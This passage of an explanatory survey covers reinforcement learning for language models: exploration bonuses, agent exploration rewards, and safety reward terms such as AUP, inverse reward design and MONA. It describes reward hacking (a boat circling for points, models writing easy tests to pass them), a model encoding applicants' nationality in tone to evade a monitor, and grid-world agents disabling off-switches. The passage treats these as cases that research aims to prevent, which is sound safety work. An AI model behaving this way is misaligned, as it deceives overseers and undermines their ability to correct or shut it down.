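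*ExTra* uses uncertainty to choose where to restart, not as a reward. When every attempt in a group fails, it takes the unfinished solution with the lowest uncertainty and later has the model continue from it. If that raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the probability that eight attempts all fail drops from 92% to 43%. Go-Explore similarly returned to promising places in Montezuma's Revenge. For a language model, returning takes no extra work because the saved state is just text.

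Restarting alone raised accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2, probably because the model kept extending similar beginnings. Restarting and the novelty bonus together raised accuracy by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8 over GRPO. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the gains were only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

### Whether training adds new abilities

In 2025, several groups, including Yue and colleagues, reported that models produce less varied solutions after training in this way. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the evidence, a trained model solves more problems than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets several hundred. On one reading, this training only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce.

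Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show the pattern, but not in every case. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, and then how many of 30 AIME problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | Accuracy of one answer | Solved, AIME 2025 | Solved, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.3% | 16 | 21 |
| GRPO, 120 steps | 40.5% | 15 | 23 |
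| GRPO, 260 steps | 41.0% | 14 | 21 |
| GRPO with MERCI, 120 steps | 42.2% | 18 | 24 |

GRPO doubled the accuracy of a single answer but hardly changed the number of problems the model could solve given several attempts, and longer training reduced that number. The loss was larger when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On Spider, a set of questions it hadn't trained on, the accuracy of its most likely answer rose from 69.0% to 74.7%, while pass@16 fell from 94.6% to 82.9%. MERCI raised pass@16 to only 85.6%.

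In Dai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GRPO raised pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 8.4% to 41.9%. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show what the original model could do, and some of its failures may have come from answers in the wrong format. Still, how a trained model compares with its original clearly depends on the model and on k.

Pass@k is also a doubtful measure of ability when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. A model that narrowed each problem down to 50 equally likely answers, including the correct one, would solve over 99%. An original model that makes many varied guesses can therefore score higher than a trained one without being better at mathematics. This objection is weaker for database queries, which are much harder to guess.

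If the loss of variety comes from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train for pass@K directly, without a novelty bonus. Each answer's credit is how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others, so a correct answer earns credit only if all the others are wrong. For K = 8, a correct answer's expected credit is 0.93 on a problem the model solves 1% of the time and almost zero on one it solves 90% of the time. This concentrates training on problems where one more correct answer makes a difference.

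Their method subtracts a baseline from this credit to reduce noise. Compared with an earlier method for the same objective, it raised average pass@256 by 2.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also avoids the need to balance a bonus against the task reward. But if every answer in a group is wrong, none improves on the others, so the model again learns nothing.

These results, like the gains from novelty bonuses, are evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety. They don't show that a model has acquired a new ability, though the difference between gaining an ability and using an existing one more reliably may be one of degree. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the original model could already solve it in principle. But it had only about a 5% chance of doing so in 512 attempts, so for most users the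 trained model has gained an ability.

A stricter test would use only problems that the original model can't solve. Song and colleagues assembled a set of problems that the model had failed 512 times in a row, which is about as strict as is practical with sampling. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts still has a 60% chance of getting into such a set.

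## Exploration rewards for language-model agents

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in one reply, a novelty bonus can only be based on the text the model writes. An agent that acts in an environment also receives an observation after each action, such as the contents of a drawer, a search result or an error message. A designer can then measure novelty in the observations, which makes the bonus harder to earn with odd wording. For example, an agent that words its attempts to open a locked drawer in ten different ways gets the same reply each time, so the new wording doesn't make its observations more novel.

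Four experiments from 2026 tested rewards for exploring an environment or consulting sources. Three of them found a gain over training on the task reward alone.

### How task rewards can discourage exploration

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, first measured how much agents explore when they have no task. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments; and TextCraft, a crafting game. They told each agent to learn what it could in up to 100 steps. For each environment they had a list of checkpoints, which were places, objects and actions that work there. An agent's coverage was the share of these checkpoints it discovered.

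Training with GRPO on tasks alone reduced the average share of checkpoints that Qwen3-4B covered from 28.5% to 18.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In one simulated bedroom, a task-trained agent that had been given no task looked around once, replied "done" and stopped. Its training had rewarded it only for completing tasks.

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in a model that could consult a textbook while writing mathematical proofs. Training it with a reward only for correct proofs raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts in which it opened the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. The researchers suggest that the model needed the book less as it got better at solving problems unaided. Skipping the book is sensible when the model already knows enough,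 but a bad habit on unfamiliar problems.

### Charging for repeated observations

Task-trained agents can also get stuck. Ye and colleagues describe one that tried to cool a mug while standing away from the fridge. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the command until it ran out of steps.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, discourage this with a penalty. The agent's memory holds every observation from the current episode, and the intrinsic reward is

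- −c, if the new observation is already in memory
- 0, if it is new.

The researchers set c to one fortieth of the reward for success. A program checks for repeats by comparing the texts exactly.

ALFWorld returns the same message for every impossible action, so the first one in an episode carries no penalty, but each later one incurs the penalty c for a repeated observation, even if the action is different. If success is worth 1 and c is 0.025, an agent that succeeds after ten repeated observations gets a total reward of 0.75 without discounting, and an agent that fails after 40 gets −1.

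A bonus of the same size for every new observation would give the agent a reason to tour the house before starting its task. With a penalty, touring adds at most zero reward. But the penalty doesn't have the potential-based form, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Some tasks require the agent to return to a place it has already seen, and it may be penalized for doing so, though the small size of c limits the harm.

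Random text would cause a different problem. If every observation included the current time, no two would match and the penalty would never apply. But the agent would get no reward for watching the time change, unlike a curious agent in front of a noisy television.

Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct twice with the same settings, once with the penalty and once without. After 100 training steps, the agent with the penalty succeeded in 57.8% of 128 test episodes, compared with 39.1% for the other. In household scenes that neither had trained on, the success rates were 52.3% and 34.4%. In familiar scenes, repeats made up 37% of observations for the agent with the penalty and 59% for the one without.

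The order in which these differences appeared supports the researchers' explanation. By step 50, the agent with the penalty was seeing about 22 distinct observations per training episode, compared with 15 for the agent without it, but both succeeded in about 21% of episodes. The agent with the penalty took the lead in training success later. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and a comparison after 100 steps can't show whether the other agent would eventually have caught up.

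After 300 training steps, the penalty agent reached 94.0% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. ProxMO, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 90.6% and 67.1%. Those figures come from another paper and a different learning algorithm, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the penalty. Much of the gain on WebShop may have another cause, because the penalty hardly reduced the repetition it was meant to prevent. About 41% of the agent's steps there were still repetitive, compared with 43% for an agent the researchers trained with another algorithm, GiGPO.

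### Separating exploration from the task

Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration only in attempts separate from the task. Their agent made one attempt at pure exploration for every five attempts at a task. A task attempt earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. An exploration attempt earned the fraction of checkpoints it found, so finding 12 of 20 earned 0.6. GRPO compared each exploration attempt only with other explorations of the same environment.

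The agent therefore can't earn more by wandering around when it should be finishing a task, because the two rewards never compete within an episode. The designer no longer has to choose the weight β of an added reward, but has to choose the mix of attempts instead. The researchers varied this mix for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld while keeping the total amount of training the same:

| Task attempts : exploration attempts | Success on tasks |
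|---|---|
| Tasks only | 84.6% |
| 10 : 1 | 87.9% |
| 5 : 1 | 90.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.1% |
| 1 : 3 | 82.7% |
| 1 : 10 | 60.9% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% |

Agents trained on the best mix, 5:1, had a sixth fewer task attempts than task-only agents, but their average success across the three environments was higher. It rose from 73.9% to 77.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 68.4% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. These agents also got stuck less often, with the rate of repeated actions in failed episodes falling from 63.4% to 24.9%.

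These agents could also explore before a task, write a summary of what they found, and then use it in the task. This raised their averages further, to 79.5% and 73.1%. Exploring first gave them extra steps in the environment, but the task-only agents had the same opportunity and did slightly worse with the summaries than without them. Their exploration was so shallow that the summaries apparently distracted them more than they helped.

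The method depends on the list of checkpoints, which a program extracts from the simulator's internal state. Coverage is therefore not strictly an intrinsic reward, because it uses knowledge that the agent doesn't have. In ALFWorld the list includes the objects that matter for the tasks and the actions that work on them, so the reward also resembles shaping. This may be why exploration training alone raised Qwen3-4B's success on ALFWorld tasks from 30.9% to 49.7%, without any reward for completing them. Because the list is fixed, the agent earns nothing for finding random text. But to train an agent on real websites, a designer would need another way to decide which discoveries to reward.

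### Paying for a look at the textbook

Kong and colleagues rewarded their model for consulting a source. They collected 5,183 proof problems from 158 mathematics textbooks and removed the solutions to the exercises. The model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, could read the table of contents, search for keywords and open sections in at most eight rounds per problem. Another language model compared each proof with the hidden solution and accepted it only if it judged the proof correct in all eight separate reviews.

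The reward was

- −1 for a wrong proof
- 1 for a correct proof without the book
- 1 + β for a correct proof after at least one successful use of the book.

The bonus β for browsing the book shrank from 1 to 0.25 over 50 training steps, so a correct proof with browsing earned a total reward of 2 at the start and 1.25 at the end. Browsing earned nothing if the proof was wrong. The bonus was also crude, because a glance at the table of contents earned as much as reading the right section.

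The effect of shrinking the bonus depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose all eight proofs in a group are correct and four of them used the book. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether β is 1 or 0.25. With standard GRPO, a smaller bonus therefore matters only when the group also contains wrong proofs.

With the bonus, the model used the book in 79.9% of attempts, and its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.0%. The gain was 1.1 points on new problems from textbooks in the training set, 2.0 on problems from other textbooks, and 2.9 on probability and statistics, a subject excluded from training. The differences are small but fit the idea that looking things up helps most on material the model has learned least about.

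The model also made an average of 5.9 calls to the book per attempt, many of them probably unnecessary. Kong and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the original model grade every round. A harmful call, such as a redundant search, scored 0.5, and any other call scored 1. The advantage for the text in each round then became

A + |A| × (score − average score)

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt. Suppose a successful proof has an advantage of 1 and two equally long rounds, one useful and one harmful. The average score is 0.75, so the useful round gets 1.25 and the harmful one 0.75. Adding this to the bonus raised accuracy to 79.5% and cut the calls to 3.0 per attempt. The best version thus used the book less than the version with the bonus alone.

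A further test shows that the trained model drew on the book. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.7% without access to the book, and to 74.6% when the researchers removed the section that a problem came from and its eight nearest neighbours. Removing nine sections from elsewhere in the book made no difference.

### A bonus with little room to help

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the only one of the four experiments that showed no gain, reported in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a set of ten paragraphs. The hardest questions need two linked searches, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person comes from.

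A correct answer earned 1. In one version, an attempt also earned 0.1, whether or not its answer was correct, if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. A batch contained eight attempts at each of two questions, so the bonus mainly compared an attempt with the seven others at the same question. It did not take earlier batches into account. Because wrong answers could earn the bonus, it could, like the bonus in CDE, train the agent to repeat an unusual failure.

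PASS@(k,T) is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of search. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the original model solved 77 of 100 linked questions. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 81, while training with the bonus raised it to 78.

However, the run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000 because of a memory conflict on a shared cluster. The run without the bonus was also at 78 at step 850 and reached 81 only at the end. The comparison therefore gives no good evidence that the bonus did harm, and none that it helped.

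Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus had little room to help because the agent's searches were already varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model used an average of 40 different sequences of queries. Training on the task reward alone raised this to about 45. The evidence is indirect because the researchers counted differently worded queries, which could still retrieve the same paragraphs, while the bonus depended on which paragraphs were retrieved.

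The study's main claim is that training with the task reward alone lets agents solve questions that the original model can't, but the evidence for this also comes from only a few questions. The trained agent solved five that the original had failed 64 times, and failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

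The table compares each exploration reward with the most similar training without it.

| Experiment | Exploration reward | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupty and colleagues | Penalty for repeated observations | ALFWorld, familiar scenes, after 100 steps | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Coverage of checkpoints, in separate episodes | Three text environments, Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 77.2% |
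| Kong and colleagues | Bonus for using a textbook, if the proof is correct | Mathematical proofs | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Bonus for retrieving an unusual set of paragraphs | Linked questions, 64 attempts | 81% | 78% (run cut short) |

The penalty's much larger gain may be due more to the model being small and early in its training than to a better reward. The other results suggest that exploration rewards help when task training has narrowed an agent's behaviour. Task training had reduced coverage in Ye and colleagues' experiment and textbook use in Kong and colleagues', and an exploration reward helped in both. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, task training hadn't reduced the variety of searches, so there was no such loss to repair. The four experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this pattern, but a designer could check whether task training is narrowing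 an agent's behaviour before adding a bonus.

### Thirty hours on an island

An agent can also explore without an exploration reward. In the MIT study *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent received the positions of objects as text and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Whenever it stopped, a program prompted it to continue.

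The agents had no task, but a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Every hour the island reset, and each agent lost its conversation history and kept only the text files it had written.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled a rock at blocks and tested the island's physics. According to elDiarioAR's *Una IA abandonada en una isla desierta virtual inventa sus propios juegos*, an Argentine news report, six of them discovered that a block flies much further when thrown in mid-jump, which the simulation's designers hadn't known.

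The researchers then assigned tasks to these agents and to fresh copies that had never been on the island. When asked to carry objects to the highest peak, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 there, compared with 3.5 for the fresh copies.

The gain came from the agents' notes. The 30 hours didn't change the language model, so an agent could carry its experience forward only in its files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by deleting individual entries. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala virtuální tělo a volnost. Při hraní objevila nečekané fyzikální zákonitosti* reports that when they removed the mid-jump throw from one agent's notes, the time it needed to get a first block onto the peak rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Another agent had wrongly written that it must build towers by throwing blocks, and it did better once that entry was deleted.

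The curious agents in Doom and Super Mario kept what they had learned in their network weights. An island agent's knowledge is text, which a person can read, correct or give to another agent. Ye and colleagues similarly gave one agent's findings to another. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of their checkpoints, and its summaries raised Qwen3-4B's task success by an average of 8.6 points, while summaries from Qwen3-4B's own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

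The island comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that experience of a place helps. It doesn't show that 30 hours of free exploration are better than 30 hours of practice at the set tasks. The instruction to be curious may also have influenced what the agents did, although the researchers tested this by running five more agents without the file containing that instruction.

### What companies' results can tell us

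Induction Labs, an AI company, says its method, intrinsic discovery, lets a model choose what to explore and produce its own training data. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports the company's claim that the model explored a computer terminal and reached up to five times as many different states as an agent with a fixed policy. The company then used only this experience to train a world model, which predicts how a terminal will respond to commands. It says this model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, a test of terminal simulation.

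Both results are the company's own, and neither comparison is very demanding. An agent with a fixed policy tends to keep producing similar experience, so exceeding its variety is fairly easy. A count of different states can also include worthless ones, such as screens of random numbers. The second result is more informative because it measures whether the data is useful, but it compares a model trained specifically to simulate terminals with a general-purpose one. Predicting a terminal's response is also a different skill from using the terminal to complete a task.

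It is harder to tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use exploration rewards to train their leading models. The four training experiments used openly available models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and what helps a small model may add little to a much larger one. Claude Opus 4.5's high coverage could come from an exploration reward, but also from task rewards in many different environments or from examples in its training text.

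## Reward terms designed to prevent harm

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for getting around it. The researchers expected the score to reflect good racing and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, hitting them just as they came back. It never finished the race and kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

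This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The boat resembles the bicycle that rode in circles, and Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. In OpenAI's account, however, the score was the task reward itself, and there was no separate reward for finishing. The designers needed to change the task reward, because adding potential-based shaping to it would have left circling as the best policy and might have helped the agent find it sooner.

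### Changing which path is best

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, without discounting. A short path takes 4 steps but breaks a vase, while a detour takes 6 steps and leaves it intact. The designer wants the vase to survive but has left it out of the reward.

First, the designer tries potential-based shaping. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. On either path, the shaping rewards add up to 0 − (−4) = 4. The designer then replaces the shaping with a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase.

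| Path | Task reward alone | With shaping | With the vase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path, breaks the vase | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Shaping leaves the short path 2 points ahead, so the best policy still breaks the vase. The penalty puts the detour 1 point ahead. A penalty of 1 would be too small, because the short path would still score 5 to the detour's 4.

Making the potential depend on whether the vase is broken doesn't help either. Suppose the potential of every unfinished state is 3 points lower if the vase is broken. The robot loses 3 points when it breaks the vase, but gets them back when it reaches the goal, where the potential must be zero. A safety term has to be able to change the optimal policy, and the proof of policy invariance shows that potential-based shaping can't.

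The vase penalty works only because the designer thought of the vase. A robot in a real house could also scratch the floor or let the cat out, and no designer can list everything that might go wrong.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that doesn't need such a list. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent estimates how well it could achieve these goals, without pursuing them, and loses reward for actions that change that ability.

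Breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves the vase. The researchers reasoned that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to do what the designer intended. If the reward is wrong, the designer can then correct it before the agent does something irreversible.

Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the action value for auxiliary goal i, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The method uses

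penalty = the sum of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| over all auxiliary goals

scale = the sum of Qᵢ(s,∅) over all auxiliary goals

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 5 if the agent does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the first to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.27.

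An earlier proposal for limiting side effects was to penalise empowerment, the same measure of control that some curious agents receive as a reward. The idea was that an agent with more control can cause larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

### The comparison with doing nothing

A side-effect penalty based on the difference between the world now and the world at the start also penalises changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. This gives the agent a reason to prevent them.

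Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. The intact vase counts as a side effect, so the robot may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so leaving the vase alone after the rescue incurs no penalty.

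Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. If someone is about to switch the agent off, it will soon be unable to achieve most of those goals. Disabling the off-switch would preserve that ability, so a penalty for decreases alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so. AUP penalises this action because it leaves the agent able to achieve more than if it had done nothing.

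The researchers tested these choices in five small grid worlds, normally with 30 random auxiliary goals. In four of them, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the conveyor-belt world it received a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase.

| What the agent should not do | Ordinary Q-learning | Full AUP | Versions of AUP that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | None |
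| Bump into a person | Failed | Passed | None |
| Disable its off-switch | Failed | Passed | Comparison with the start, penalty for losses only, Q-learning version |
| Rescue a vase and put it back on the belt | Passed | Passed | Comparison with never having acted |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Comparison with the start |

In the off-switch world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to let the shutdown happen and leave the task unfinished. Because the task reward alone favours disabling the switch, potential-based shaping could not have made shutdown the best policy.

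Full AUP had the advantage of planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of each world. The Q-learning version compared actions over a single step and failed the off-switch test. Its auxiliary values allowed for doing nothing now and disabling the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seemed to change very little. With the discount factor in these tests and an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 instead of 250.

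In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. If achieving one goal had little to do with achieving another, the agent would have needed a huge number of random goals to include one relevant to the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated.

The strength of the penalty, λ, affects whether the agent finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so penalty / scale equals 1 and the agent earns 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67, it still gains 0.33 by finishing. With λ above 1, it loses reward by finishing, and in the experiments it never finished.

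### Side effects in a larger game

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Its task reward ignored the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these green patterns.

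Here a single auxiliary goal replaced the 30 random ones. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned the action values for this reward over another million steps. Finally, it trained on the task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

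| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A simpler penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the four tasks. But agents trained with it consistently earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. It penalized moving a crate that the agent could easily move back as heavily as permanent damage, whereas AUP penalized reversible changes only lightly.

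The researchers tested these agents on the same levels used for training. In another experiment on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even the worst AUP setting did better than PPO. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Choosing λ remained a problem. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP with a method that adjusts λ as the agent runs. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

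Turner and colleagues also warn that where a penalty lowers performance, competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

AUP takes the written reward as given and subtracts a penalty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot then meets lava and follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight in.

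The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind during training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward the designer wrote to the true rewards that could explain it. A parameter, β, sets how competent the robot assumes the designer to be, and a higher β means a more competent designer. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly.

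Suppose the designer can write one of two rewards, the first sending the robot around the grass and the second sending it across. If the designer wants to protect the grass, going around is worth 3 and crossing is worth 1. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the first reward is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. If the designer prefers the robot to cross the grass, the values are swapped and the probability is about 12%. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to both preferences and receives the first reward would then assign a probability of about 88% to the designer wanting to protect the grass.

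The same reasoning leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged, because the training environment contained no lava. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have been equally likely to write this reward.

The robot must also act on this uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises the average would cross it to save a step. The researchers instead sampled possible rewards from the robot's beliefs and had it plan for the worst of them at each step, so it treats lava as worth −10 and drives around it.

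In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. This held even when the robot received only 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which directly identified lava. Results were worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar kinds of ground, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

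Another test used two sensors whose readings always matched in training but differed on lava. One sensor gave the reading for the target, and the other gave the reading for grass. The literal robot could drive onto the lava to collect the reward, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is slow in complex environments. It can't find the true reward if none of the rewards it considers are close to it.

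Inverse reward design probably wouldn't have helped the boat in CoastRunners. The method assumes that the written reward works well in training and fails somewhere new, but the boat went wrong in the game it trained on. An agent that inferred the designer's wishes from the behaviour the score rewarded in training might have concluded that the designer wanted it to circle the lagoon.

### Rewarding one approved step at a time

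Some reward hacks take a single action, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. Others take several actions that earn reward only in combination, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. These multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because each step can look harmless. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent them without having to detect them.

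MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, ignores rewards from later steps and trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Leaving out later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

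In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first reward came from another model, which scored the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the difficult cases. The second reward depended on how many of those tests the program passed.

Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for writing tests, whether they are easy or thorough. The program would then pass all the easy tests, earning another 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA compares only the first rewards, which are equal, so training gives the model no reason to make the tests easier.

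The researchers ran both methods ten times with the same rewards. Models trained the ordinary way earned higher measured rewards, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both kinds of model tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary ones learned it. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

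In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were deliberately biased, so nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. They had learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA models scored about as well as they could without this information, and changing the nationality didn't affect their decisions.

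The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed both in, for two rewards, but a MONA agent didn't. The researchers also added noise to the approval to make it less accurate. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a planning distance at which it succeeded without cheating.

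### How MONA differs from shaping

Farquhar and colleagues call approval "a kind of reward shaping" because it guides the agent before the task is finished. But shaping often works best when the early reward reflects the value of later outcomes. An ideal potential does this because it equals the best return available from each state.

That would defeat the purpose of MONA. In the programming example, the ideal potential is 1 after the model writes easy tests and 0.6 after it writes thorough ones. Easy tests would earn 0.4 more as soon as the model wrote them, so even a model trained one step at a time would learn the hack. For this reason, approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

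The researchers confirmed this with the loan applications. They replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a frozen model's decision based on each summary. The model in training soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary again, because the frozen model responded to it. The same rule excludes step rewards for mathematical reasoning that depend on how often a model succeeds when completing a partial solution. This matters less in mathematics if the final answer is easy to check.

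Even forecasting the reward can bring the problem back. If the overseer asked a prediction market to forecast the reward for each loan summary, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack.

MONA also prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, ruling out such moves would only make the agent play worse, because the reward for winning is correct. But when the reward may be faulty, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could be either an excellent solution or a way to exploit the reward.

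Under MONA, a model can still take harmful single actions. In the programming task, it could write a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Training can also reward the model for making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

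### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

MONA works partly by limiting what the reward may depend on. OpenAI recommends a different limit in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that the automated graders scoring a model's work during reinforcement learning should not see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

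Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader that sets its reward can help preserve evidence of misbehaviour, even though the grader may then miss some cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intent to misbehave. A monitor, a separate system that looks for dangerous behaviour, can use that evidence. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model can earn more by leaving out the intent and still misbehaving.

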